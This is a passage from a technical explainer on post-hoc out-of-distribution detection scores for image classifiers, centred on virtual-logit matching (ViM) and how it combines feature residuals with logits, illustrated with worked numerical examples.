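# Virtual-logit matching (ViM) and other scores that combine feature residuals with logits

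## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a classifier's features and logits

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that differ in kind from a model's training data. For an image classifier, an image usually counts as in-distribution (ID) if it shows one of the training classes and as OOD if it shows none. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for the task, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which is still ID for a classifier with a dog class.

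An ordinary classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes with no option for "none of these", and it may be confident even when an image is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, mention a crab that a classifier confidently put in the class "clapping". Their method, virtual-logit matching (ViM), uses both the feature vector and the logits to look for signs that an input is unfamiliar. The classifier already computes both when it classifies an image.

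### From image to feature to logits

ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers. Each grid records how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. The network then averages each grid down to one number, and the resulting list of 2,048 numbers is the feature, x.

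The vision transformer ViT-B/16, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels (196 of them at this image size). It passes the patches through 12 layers together with one extra vector, the class token. The feature is the final state of the class token, a vector of 768 numbers.

From here on the two networks work alike. A last linear layer turns the N numbers of the feature into C class scores, the logits:

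l = Wᵀx + b

W is a table of weights with N rows and C columns, and b is a list of C constants, the bias. Logit i is the inner product of x with column i of W, plus b_i, so it is large when the feature points the same way as the weights of class i. Both networks commonly come trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. That makes C = 1000 for both, with N = 2048 for ResNet-50 and N = 768 for ViT-B/16. Softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

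p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest p_i. Each stage is computed only from the one before, so later stages cannot recover any information about the image that an earlier stage discards.

### Post-hoc scores and how to grade them

A post-hoc out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a number computed for each input from a trained network, without retraining. The user picks a threshold and flags every input on the wrong side of it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, that this approach is practical because the score can be added to an existing system and works regardless of the network's architecture or training loss. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, use a stricter definition that also rules out using OOD samples for calibration, since nobody knows in advance what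 OOD inputs will appear.

Krumpl and colleagues group such detectors by the information they use: the network's outputs, the features entering the last layer, both of these, features from earlier layers, or gradients. They classify ViM as "hybrid", along with methods that only clip or prune the features before computing logits. Below, "hybrid" refers only to scores that combine a subspace-based measure of the feature with the logits or the energy.

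Two measures are the most common in the literature, and an example shows how they work. Suppose a score that is higher for less familiar images gives 20 ID images the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and gives five OOD images the values 10.5, 17.5, 21, 24 and 30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. There are 100 possible pairs here. The OOD image at 10.5 scores higher than 10 ID images, the one at 17.5 scores higher than 17, and the other three score higher than all 20. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 87 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

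FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID images. In the example, that threshold is 19, which accepts 19 of the 20 ID images. Two of the five OOD images score below it and are also accepted, so FPR95 is 40%. Lower is better. FPR95 can change sharply when a single score changes. If the second OOD image had scored 19.5 instead of 17.5, FPR95 would halve to 20%, while AUROC would rise only slightly, to 89%.

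The "false positives" in FPR95 are usually OOD images accepted as ID, because most papers treat ID as the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD images. With five OOD images, reaching 95% requires detecting all five. This moves the threshold to just below 10.5, which also rejects ten ID images, so the same scores now give an FPR95 of 50%. FPR95 values from the two definitions should not be listed side by side in a table. AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is flipped, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

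Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores changes neither measure. A formula can therefore be replaced with a simpler one that gives the same order.

### The test sets

Most OOD images for these tests come from datasets that other researchers built for other purposes. In *MOS* (2021), Huang and Li assembled four sets for ImageNet classifiers that later papers reused heavily. They used selections from iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and all of Textures, which dates from *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013). Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced ImageNet-O in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). OOD sets are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD otherwise.

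| Test set | Contents | Near or far |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 plant photographs from 110 classes chosen as absent from ImageNet | Far for ImageNet |
| Textures | 5,640 web images illustrating 47 texture words | Far for ImageNet and CIFAR |
| SUN | 10,000 nature scenes from 50 categories | Far for ImageNet by content; OpenOOD does not grade it |
| Places | 10,000 scenes from 50 categories | Far for ImageNet by content; the larger Places365 is far for CIFAR |
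| ImageNet-O | 2,000 images from outside the 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 confidently misclassifies | Near for ImageNet |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 hand-checked photographs from Flickr | Far for ImageNet |
| SVHN | Photographs of digits | Far for CIFAR |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Small images, 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes | Usually the ID set; near for each other |

Wang and colleagues, who proposed ViM, also built OpenImage-O. They started from the Open Images test set, 125,436 pictures gathered without a list of search tags. Labellers compared each picture with the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier rated most likely. At least two people judged each picture independently, and it went into OpenImage-O only if they agreed that it belonged to none of the ten. This is more careful than picking whole categories by name, which let many ImageNet objects into the other sets. *In or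 Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports ImageNet objects in 59.5% of Places images.

ImageNet-O consists of images selected because a ResNet-50 gave them high softmax confidence. This selection puts detectors that rely on softmax confidence at a disadvantage, so outperforming them on ImageNet-O is weaker evidence of a better method than outperforming them by the same margin on other datasets.

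Which datasets count as "near" or "far" has also changed. In 2022 Yang and colleagues counted Textures, SVHN and the handwritten digits of MNIST as far from ImageNet, but not iNaturalist or OpenImage-O. A year later Zhang and colleagues counted those two as far, and SSB-hard and NINCO as near. They based the ImageNet split on how well detectors did on each dataset, because with 1,000 varied classes there is no obvious way to split by meaning. For ImageNet, then, detectors do worse on near-OOD images partly by definition. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, instead measured distances between image embeddings and found SVHN at a middle distance from CIFAR.

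### Three scores from the logits

The oldest of the three is the maximum softmax probability, max_i p_i, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. A low value suggests that the input is OOD. The score worked well on small problems, separating CIFAR-10 test images from SUN scenes with an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier. It does much worse with many classes. When Huang and Li trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, the baseline's FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

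*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) attributes low softmax confidence on familiar images to look-alike classes. Suppose a classifier sees a clear photograph of a dog and gives two similar breeds a logit of 12 each and every other class a logit close to zero. Softmax splits the probability between the two breeds, so the confidence is only about 0.5 even though the image is familiar. The paper instead uses the maximum logit, max_i l_i, as the score, which stays at 12. This change raised mean AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% for a Places365 scene classifier and from 85.2% to 87.2% for an ImageNet classifier, but made almost no difference for CIFAR-10.

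The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits. It ranks inputs by their log-sum-exp:

LSE = ln Σ_i exp(l_i)

At temperature 1, the energy is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits, so in-distribution images should have low energy and high log-sum-exp. Log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum that lies between the largest logit and that logit plus ln C, where C is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes, ln C is about 6.9.

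Consider a classifier with three classes and two images, one with logits (10, 4, 2) and the other with logits (4, −2, −4). The second list is the first with 6 taken off every entry. Softmax gives both images the same probabilities, about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0003, because the common factor exp(−6) appears above and below the fraction line and cancels. The log-sum-exps are 10.003 and 4.003. Adding a constant c to every logit always adds exactly c to the log-sum-exp, and also to the maximum logit, while the softmax stays put. The relation between the three scores is exact:

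ln(max_i p_i) = max_i l_i − LSE

The maximum logit and the log-sum-exp both tend to be higher for familiar images, and subtracting one from the other to get the log of the softmax confidence removes most of that difference. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN digit have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but log-sum-exps of 11.19 and 7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that familiar images have a higher log-sum-exp because training raises the logit of the correct class, which lowers the energy of training images. But the usual training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so adding a constant to every logit would leave the loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not fix the overall level of the logits or guarantee a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The gap is a tendency that one has to check by experiment.

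Experiments mostly favor the energy score, though not uniformly. On a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD sets, Liu and colleagues cut average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% by switching from softmax to energy. Average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on Textures and SVHN. Later, broader tests gave less favorable results for post-hoc scores in general. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran eleven detectors on many ImageNet networks, using individually checked images, and found that many of the detectors did not consistently beat maximum softmax probability. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50 and found none that was best throughout.

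### Principal components and projection

A score computed from the feature itself needs a description of where training features normally lie. Principal component analysis provides a simple one by finding the few directions along which the training features vary most.

In a simple example, a network's features have only two numbers, so each training image is a dot on graph paper. The dots form a long, thin cloud through the origin that rises three squares for every four across. The first principal direction runs along the cloud and has coordinates (0.8, 0.6). The second is at right angles to the first, and the dots hardly vary along it.

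Suppose a new image lies at (5, 0). Its orthogonal projection onto the long line is the point where a perpendicular from (5, 0) meets the line. The inner product of (5, 0) with the line's unit vector, (0.8, 0.6), is 4, so the projection is 4 units along the line, at (3.2, 2.4). Subtracting the projection from (5, 0) leaves a remainder of (1.8, −2.4), which is perpendicular to the line and has length 3. An image at (4, 3) is also 5 units from the origin, but it lies on the line and has no remainder, so distance from the line separates the two images.

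The procedure is the same for features with 2,048 numbers, except that it keeps D directions instead of one. It subtracts a reference point m from every training feature and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix X. The eigenvectors of XᵀX are the principal directions, and each eigenvalue divided by the number of rows is the mean squared coordinate of the shifted features along its direction. The D eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues form the columns of a matrix U. The projection of a new feature x is UUᵀ(x − m), and the remainder is (x − m) − UUᵀ(x − m).

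Both D and the reference point m must be chosen. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who use projection to clean up features before scoring them, set D by keeping enough directions to preserve a chosen fraction of the variance. For m, they use the mean of the training features, as textbooks do, whereas Wang and colleagues use a point computed from W and b. ViM adds to the logits the residual norm, which is the length of the remainder measured from that point.

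## The feature residual and what the logits leave out

### Computing the residual

To build the matrix X, Wang and colleagues draw 200,000 images at random from the ImageNet training set and use the origin o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b as the reference point. The D leading eigenvectors of XᵀX span the principal subspace P. The other N − D eigenvectors, each of length one, form the columns of a matrix R, and the residual norm of a new feature is

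r = ‖Rᵀ(x − o)‖

The residual is the vector RRᵀ(x − o), which has N entries. Because the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors, the residual has the same norm as Rᵀ(x − o), which has fewer entries. A program can therefore compute the norm without building the residual.

With the paper's settings, D is 1,000 for ResNet-50, so R is a 2,048 × 1,048 matrix. For ViT-B/16, D is 512 and R is 768 × 256. Computing r for one ResNet-50 image takes about 2.1 million multiplications, roughly as many as the network's last layer.

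The eigenvalues also give the typical size of r on the training images. If X has K rows and λ_1 to λ_N are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, largest first, the average of r² over the rows is (λ_{D+1} + … + λ_N) / K. No other D-dimensional subspace through o makes this average smaller, but the method does not guarantee anything about the residuals of OOD images.

### Feature reconstruction error

Ranking inputs by such a remainder predates ViM. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) compressed each feature to a shorter vector, mapped it back to full length, and used the distance between the original and the reconstruction as an OOD score, which they called the feature reconstruction error. When the compression is ordinary principal component analysis, the reconstruction is the projection onto the principal directions,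 so the error is a residual norm measured from the training mean instead of from o. Ndiour and colleagues tested both ordinary principal component analysis and the kernel version, which can follow curved surfaces, although Wang and colleagues describe their method as nonlinear.

Ndiour and colleagues' other score was the likelihood of the compressed feature under a bell-shaped distribution fitted to each class. This likelihood misses features that lie far outside the subspace but project onto a point in the middle of a class. The reconstruction error detects these features, and they called the two scores "complementary by design", but left combining them to future work. ViM makes a similar combination, with the logits in place of the likelihood.

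On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, the linear reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 96.7% at the outermost layer tested, against 93.4% for softmax confidence. One layer further in, it fell to 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing, while the kernel version reached 92.4%. The experiment used a separate OOD dataset, Tiny ImageNet, to choose how many directions to keep, which the stricter definition of a post-hoc score forbids.

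### The null space is a different subspace

It is easy to confuse the residual with another component of the feature, the part that the last layer ignores. A direction v is in the null space if Wᵀv = 0. Adding any multiple of v to a feature leaves every logit as it was. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, built an outlier score called NuSA on this fact. In the notation used here, with P_W for the projection onto the directions that the last layer does use, the score is

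NuSA(x) = ‖P_W x‖ / ‖x‖, where P_W = W(WᵀW)⁺Wᵀ

This ratio is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the space spanned by the class weights. It is 1 when the feature has no null-space component, and a low value marks an outlier. Cook and colleagues also added the ratio to the training loss of a small fully connected network. The sign of this added term is puzzling, because minimising the loss lowers the ratio for training images, while their test rejects images with a low ratio. Wang and colleagues use only the score, on networks that are already trained.

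For a given feature vector x, the null-space component (I − P_W)x depends only on the weights. The residual depends on where the training features lie, and the weights affect it only through the origin. The two can differ greatly, even in a network with three-dimensional features and two classes. Suppose the bias is zero, so that o is the zero vector, and the class weights are (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The logits are then x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ + x₂, and the null space is the third axis. Suppose also that the training features spread widely along the first and third axes and hardly at all along the second. With D = 2, the principal subspace is the plane of the first and third axes, and R is the single column (0, 1, 0).

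| Feature | Logits | Residual norm | Null-space length | NuSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | (4, −4) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 3, 0) | (7, −1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| (4, 0, 3) | (4, −4) | 0 | 3 | 0.8 |

The feature (4, 3, 0) lies where training features do not, yet it gets a perfect NuSA score. The feature (4, 0, 3) is quite ordinary, since training features vary a lot along the third axis, but it gets the worst NuSA score of the three.

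In real classifiers, the features of ordinary images also vary within the null space. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) measured this variation within each class in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, using versions of CIFAR in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. It was often larger for the rare classes, so a large null-space component may mean only that an image belongs to a rare class.

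In ResNet-50 the two subspaces happen to have the same size. If W has rank 1,000, its null space has 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 dimensions, which is also the number of columns in R. This may be one reason people confuse them. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, incorrectly describe ViM as projecting features onto the classifier's null space. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, correctly note that no theory directly links the directions in which features vary least to the directions that the classifier ignores. They add that training might still have aligned the two, but report that it had not, based on the feature direction that raises all logits equally.

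The subspaces should nearly coincide under neural collapse, which can occur late in training. The training features of each class shrink toward their class mean, and the class's weights come to point in the direction from the overall mean to that class mean. Features and weights then occupy the same directions, so the residual and the null-space component are the same apart from any difference in reference point. Networks vary greatly in how close they come to this. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured the mismatch between weights and class means, where lower is closer, and found averages of 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13, a convolutional network, and 0.85 to 1.27 for fine-tuned vision transformers. There is therefore little reason to treat the residual as a substitute for the null-space component in those transformers.

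### The argument for using both features and logits

Wang and colleagues do not lay out their case for the residual as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. ID features lie near a linear subspace of low dimension.
2. OOD features often leave that subspace.
3. The logits cannot register the departure.
4. Therefore a good score needs the feature as well as the logits.

The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, since adding the residual might help for some other reason. But the premises matter for predicting when it will help, and each is true only to a degree.

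**ID features lie near a small subspace.** The best evidence for this comes from small problems. In the ResNet-18 that Ndiour and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the features in the outermost layer they tested had 512 dimensions, but the matrix of training features had rank 85, and 29 directions held 99.5% of the variance. The next two layers in were much less compact, needing 239 of 256 directions and 463 of 512 to hold the same share. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes such compactness to neural collapse, which concentrates most of the features' energy in very few directions. It also points out that a nearest-neighbour search over the whole feature space can miss a departure outside those directions, because the departure may be tiny compared with the ordinary differences inside them. Measuring the residual separately avoids this problem.

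With 1,000 classes, the "low-dimensional" subspace takes up much more of the feature space. ViM keeps about half of the directions in ResNet-50 and two thirds in ViT-B/16. Full neural collapse would spread the 1,000 class means over 999 directions, but ViT-B/16 features have only 768 dimensions, so collapse cannot explain a small subspace in that model.

The boundary between the subspace and the residual is not sharp either. *MaRS* (2026) found that fewer than a third of the residual directions held over 90% of the residual variance in microscope images of tumours. Relative to normal variation, the OOD images, which came from a different kind of microscope slide, deviated 1.64 times as much in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. The residual norm weights every direction equally, so ordinary variation in the high-variance directions can mask a clear anomaly in a low-variance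 one.

The spread of residuals within a class also depends on the network. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found that residuals were close to normally distributed in ViT-B/16 but had much heavier tails in convolutional networks and in Swin-B, another transformer. Heavy tails mean that some familiar images have very large residuals.

**OOD features often leave the subspace**, though nothing in ordinary training requires them to. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that the training loss pulls features toward the directions that separate the known classes and biases the features of OOD images the same way, which would tend to keep them in the subspace. Whether an OOD image's features leave it depends on the image and the network.

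In Wang and colleagues' tests on BiT, a variant of ResNet, the average residual norm was 4.65 for iNaturalist, 5.04 for OpenImage-O, 5.16 for ImageNet-O and 8.16 for Textures. The AUROC of the residual alone rose in the same order, from 76.76% on iNaturalist to 97.66% on Textures. Texture images therefore tend to lie much farther from the subspace than photographs of unfamiliar plant species, most of which lie close to it.

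Later work found that the network matters as much as the images. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores, those based on residuals or reconstruction error were among the best for fine-tuned vision transformers at every distance of OOD data. For VGG-13 trained from scratch on small images, the best scores were mostly of other kinds. Shin and Kim found a similar split on the related task of telling a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. A residual score alone got an AUROC of about 75% with transformer features but only 55% to 57% with convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100. They also note that an input may look typical of the wrong class and so leave no residual, a failure that measuring the residual better could not fix.

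The argument depends on the premise that the logits cannot register the departure, so the lost information cannot be recovered from them. Wang and colleagues base this premise on the fact that the last layer maps features to a space of lower dimension.

The premise is exactly right for departures inside the null space. If v is in the null space, Wᵀ(x + v) + b = Wᵀx + b, so the logits, the softmax and the log-sum-exp all stay the same, however long v is. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024), in *FEVER-OOD*, call this a vulnerability of the energy score and note that the null space has N − rank(W) dimensions. This is at least 1,048 dimensions for ResNet-50 and at least 502 for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512-dimensional features.

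But some or all of a residual can lie outside the null space, and the premise fails for that part. Removing the residual from a feature subtracts Wᵀ times the residual vector from the logits. In the example above, the departure from (4, 0, 0) to (4, 3, 0) lies wholly outside the null space and adds 3 to both logits. The softmax probabilities stay the same because equal additions cancel. Log-sum-exp rises from about 4 to about 7, so the energy score wrongly ranks the stranger feature as more familiar. The logits preserve the information about the departure, but neither score uses it correctly. A residual term could still correct this.

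### When the feature has no more numbers than there are classes

ViT-B/16 has N = 768 and C = 1000, so its last layer maps features to a space of higher dimension, and the reason Wang and colleagues give for lost information does not apply. If W has rank 768, as one would expect of a trained matrix of this shape, its null space contains only the zero vector. NuSA then equals 1 for every image and cannot rank them. The residual still varies between images because R keeps its 256 columns, but it contains no information that is missing from the logits.

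The derivation is short. When W has rank N, the product (Wᵀ)⁺Wᵀ is the identity matrix. Applying (Wᵀ)⁺ to the logits l = Wᵀx + b therefore gives

(Wᵀ)⁺l = x + (Wᵀ)⁺b = x − o

and so

r = ‖Rᵀ(Wᵀ)⁺l‖

Anyone with an image's 1,000 logits and the fixed matrices R and W could compute its residual norm exactly, without the feature. The same holds for any full-rank last layer with N at most C.

In this case, the residual reweights the logits' information. A full-rank W multiplies movement along each of N perpendicular feature directions by a positive number, its singular value. If a singular value is 0.01, moving the feature by 5 units in that direction moves the vector of logits by only 0.05. The logits retain the information, but a score such as log-sum-exp barely changes. The pseudoinverse divides by 0.01 and restores the 5 units, which the residual norm then counts at full weight to the extent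 that the direction lies outside P. Isaac-Medina and colleagues also draw attention to these weakly transmitted directions, since two very different features can have almost the same energy even when no null space is involved.

Information is also lost later, when a score reduces 1,000 logits to one number. Shin and Kim make this point about maximum softmax probability. At any given feature of ViT-B/16, a small step in 767 of 768 mutually perpendicular directions leaves that probability unchanged to first order, even though a full-rank last layer preserves all the information in the feature. The same reasoning applies to log-sum-exp, which also has a single gradient direction at each point. The remaining case for adding the residual to the energy score is that log-sum-exp summarizes the logits poorly for this purpose. This case is weaker because a better function of the logits alone could,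 in principle, do the same job.

Two of the six networks in the ViM paper, ViT-B/16 and DeiT, have 768-number features and are in this position. Swin's features have 1,024 numbers, slightly too many to be in it. If Swin's W has rank 1,000, its null space has 24 dimensions, while the residual space under ViM's settings has 512. At most 24 independent residual directions can then leave the logits unchanged, and reaching 24 requires the null space to lie wholly inside the residual space.

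### Class-agnostic and class-dependent information

The argument also depends on the logits contributing something that the residual does not. Wang and colleagues describe the residual as class-agnostic and the logits as class-dependent. The principal subspace is computed from all training features, pooled without their labels, so the residual measures distance from the training set as a whole, while each logit compares the feature with the weights of one class.

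A residual norm does not show which class an input resembles, because the projection removes the input's position within P. In the three-number example, (4, 0, 0) belongs to the first class and (−4, 0, 0) to the second, yet both have a residual of zero, as does (0, 0, 0), which resembles neither. The log-sum-exp of the logits easily separates this last feature from the other two, since it is ln 2, about 0.7, compared with 4 for the others. However well one estimates the subspace, a residual misses OOD inputs that lie between the known classes and inside the space they span. Wang and colleagues suspect that something like this explains the residual's weak result on iNaturalist, where the task depends on fine differences between similar species.

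Taking only the residual's length also discards its direction. In *CORE*, Yang and colleagues found that direction can reveal class membership, though they studied a different remainder, the part of the feature perpendicular to the weights of the predicted class.

One could also make the residual itself depend on the class by fitting a separate subspace to each class and using the predicted class's subspace. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this with reconstruction error. The class-specific version beat the pooled version in all 32 comparisons on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on vision transformers.

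Comparing an image's residual with those of its predicted class, instead of with residuals pooled from all training images, may help less once the score includes the logits, because they already contain class information. Shin and Kim tested this on the task of detecting wrong predictions. On ViT-B/16, the class-specific comparison raised AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the residual alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax confidence. This supports ViM's design, which takes class information only from the logits, except on harder images. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the class-specific residual still improved on softmax confidence for every network they tested, while the pooled residual made ViT-B/16 worse.

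## The virtual logit and the ViM score

ViM makes the residual norm comparable to the logits by turning it into the logit of an extra "unknown" class that the network never learned. Other methods train a classifier with such a class, which requires additional data or a different training objective (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*). Wang and colleagues leave the network unchanged and compute the extra logit from a formula. The ViM score is the softmax probability of the extra class, and a high value suggests that the input is OOD.

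### Fitting

ViM is fitted once for each network. This requires the weights W and bias b of the last layer, a choice of D, and the features of K randomly chosen training images.

1. Compute the origin o from W and b, and subtract it from every training feature to form X.
2. Take R from the N − D eigenvectors of XᵀX with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Compute the residual norm r and the largest logit for each of the K images, and set

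α = (mean of max_i l_i) / (mean of r)

The constant α scales the residual norm r so that the virtual logit αr is as large, on average over the training images, as the largest real logit. The residual needs this kind of scaling because softmax exponentiates the logits, which magnifies differences between them. Suppose a network's largest logit is usually about 6 and its residual norm about 0.5. Since exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0.5) about 1.6, an unscaled residual would get a softmax probability of about 0.4%, and doubling the residual would raise this to about 0.7%. Matching the averages corrects the difference in scale but doesn't guarantee that the residual gets the best weight.

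None of the three steps uses class labels. The largest logit is the one for the class the network predicts, whether or not that prediction is correct. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.vim*, a public implementation, the fitting function accepts labels as an argument but does not use them. Fitting also uses no OOD images, but it does require training images, or at least their features, so someone who has downloaded a network's weights without its training data cannot fit ViM. Lee and colleagues raise this as a practical objection to every method that relies on training statistics.

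### Scoring

For a new image with feature x and logits l_1 to l_C, scoring also takes three steps.

1. Compute the residual norm r.
2. Multiply it by α to get the virtual logit, l_0 = αr.
3. Append l_0 to the real logits, apply softmax to all C + 1 numbers, and output the probability of the extra class:

p = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ_i exp(l_i))

A real logit is the inner product of the shifted feature x − o with the fixed weight vector of its class. Wang and colleagues describe the virtual logit as the result of replacing that vector with a subspace and the inner product with a projection. The virtual logit can also be written as an inner product. If u is the unit vector along the image's residual, the inner product of u with x − o is r, so the extra class behaves like a class with weight vector αu, which changes with each image to point along its residual. The virtual logit is therefore never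 negative, whereas real logits often are.

Adding the extra class multiplies the softmax probability of every real class by 1 − p, where p is the extra class's probability. This preserves the order of the real classes, so ViM can flag an image but cannot change its predicted label. Wang and colleagues also tried adding up these reduced probabilities within groups of related classes and using the largest total as the score, with higher values indicating a more familiar image. With BiT, this raised AUROC from 89.30% to 90.16% on iNaturalist but lowered it from 83.87% to 83.43% on ImageNet-O. With ViT-B/16, it changed AUROC by at most 0.05 points on any of the four test sets. The grouping added little and requires a hierarchy of classes, which the original ViM score does not.

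### Cost and storage

Besides the network, ViM must store only R, o and α. At four bytes per entry, R takes 8.6 megabytes for ResNet-50 and 0.8 megabytes for ViT-B/16.

Scoring is fast once the network has run. In their supplementary material, Wang and colleagues timed several scores on an ordinary processor, using already extracted features. For the 17,632 images of OpenImage-O, ViM took 1.49 seconds and the residual alone took 1.70. ViM includes all the computation of the residual score and more, so its slightly shorter time must come from the code or from chance.

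The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a feature lies from the nearest class mean relative to the spread of the training features, took 2,135 seconds, more than 1,400 times as long as ViM. Much of this gap probably comes from the implementation too. With 2,048-number features and 1,000 classes, computing the distance separately for each class takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per image. But the classes share one covariance matrix, so a program can transform the feature once and then measure ordinary distances to 1,000 transformed means. This takes about 6 million multiplications, roughly three times as many as computing ViM's residual.

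Fitting takes much more computation than scoring, since the network must first process the training images, 200,000 of them in Wang and colleagues' experiments. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) criticises ViM for requiring this computation. Memory can also be a concern, because 200,000 ResNet-50 feature vectors take up about 1.6 gigabytes. A program can avoid storing them by building up XᵀX in batches, but it then needs a second pass through the images to find α, because α depends on the mean of r and the eigenvalues give only the mean of r². Anyone who retrains or fine-tunes the network has to fit ViM again, because the features change.

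### The score as a difference

The softmax formula hides a simpler expression. Write V for exp(αr) and S for Σ exp(l_i). Then

p = V / (V + S)

1 − p = S / (V + S)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the common denominator:

p / (1 − p) = V / S

Taking logarithms gives ln V − ln S on the right. Since ln V = αr and ln S is the log-sum-exp,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = αr − LSE

The left side is the log-odds of the extra class. It rises strictly with p, so it ranks images in the same order as p. ViM therefore ranks images by the scaled residual minus the log-sum-exp. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe the same quantity as the virtual logit plus the energy, where the energy is the negative log-sum-exp.

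This form shows that increasing the residual norm by 1/α changes the log-odds as much as lowering every real logit by 1. ViM also depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding a constant c to every real logit has no effect on a softmax over the real classes alone, but it lowers ViM's log-odds by c because the virtual logit does not change.

pytorch-ood computes the difference directly and skips the softmax. This has a numerical advantage. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17, so two images with log-odds of 20 and 40 would tie if a program ranked them by p. The two forms give the same order on paper, but a computer can lose part of that order when it uses the probability.

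### Four inputs

A small network shows how the two terms combine. It has three-dimensional features and two classes, with weights w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0) and zero bias. Because the bias is zero, the origin is the zero vector and the logits are the first two coordinates of the feature. If the principal subspace is the plane of the first two axes, the residual norm is the absolute value of the third coordinate. If the mean maximum logit over the training images is 6 and the mean residual norm is 0.5, α is 6/0.5 = 12.

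Suppose that (6, 1, 0.5) is a typical ID input and that the other three inputs in the table are OOD.

| Feature | Kind | LSE | r | αr | Log-odds | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0.5) | ID | 6.007 | 0.5 | 6.0 | −0.01 | 0.498 |
| (7, 0, 1.5) | OOD | 7.001 | 1.5 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 0.99998 |
| (2, 2, 0.4) | OOD | 2.693 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| (6, 1, 0.3) | OOD | 6.007 | 0.3 | 3.6 | −2.4 | 0.08 |

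The energy score misses (7, 0, 1.5). This input has the highest log-sum-exp of the four, so energy ranks it as the most familiar. Its unusual third coordinate lies in the null space of this last layer, so it has no effect on the logits. But the residual is three times the training average and raises the log-odds to 11.

The residual score misses (2, 2, 0.4), which lies slightly closer to the principal subspace than the ID input does. The evidence is in the logits, since neither class has a high logit and the log-sum-exp is 3.3 lower than for the ID input. Peng and colleagues expect energy to do well in this situation because the evidence lies in directions that the classifier uses. ViM ranks both OOD inputs above the ID input, which neither of its two components does alone.

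All three scores fail to detect the OOD input (6, 1, 0.3). It differs from the ID input only along the third axis, so energy gives both the same score. The residual score and ViM rank the OOD input as more familiar because its residual is smaller. The problem arises before scoring, when the network gives an unfamiliar image a feature that looks ordinary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a method without training depends on the quality of the original network's features.

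### Very small and very large α

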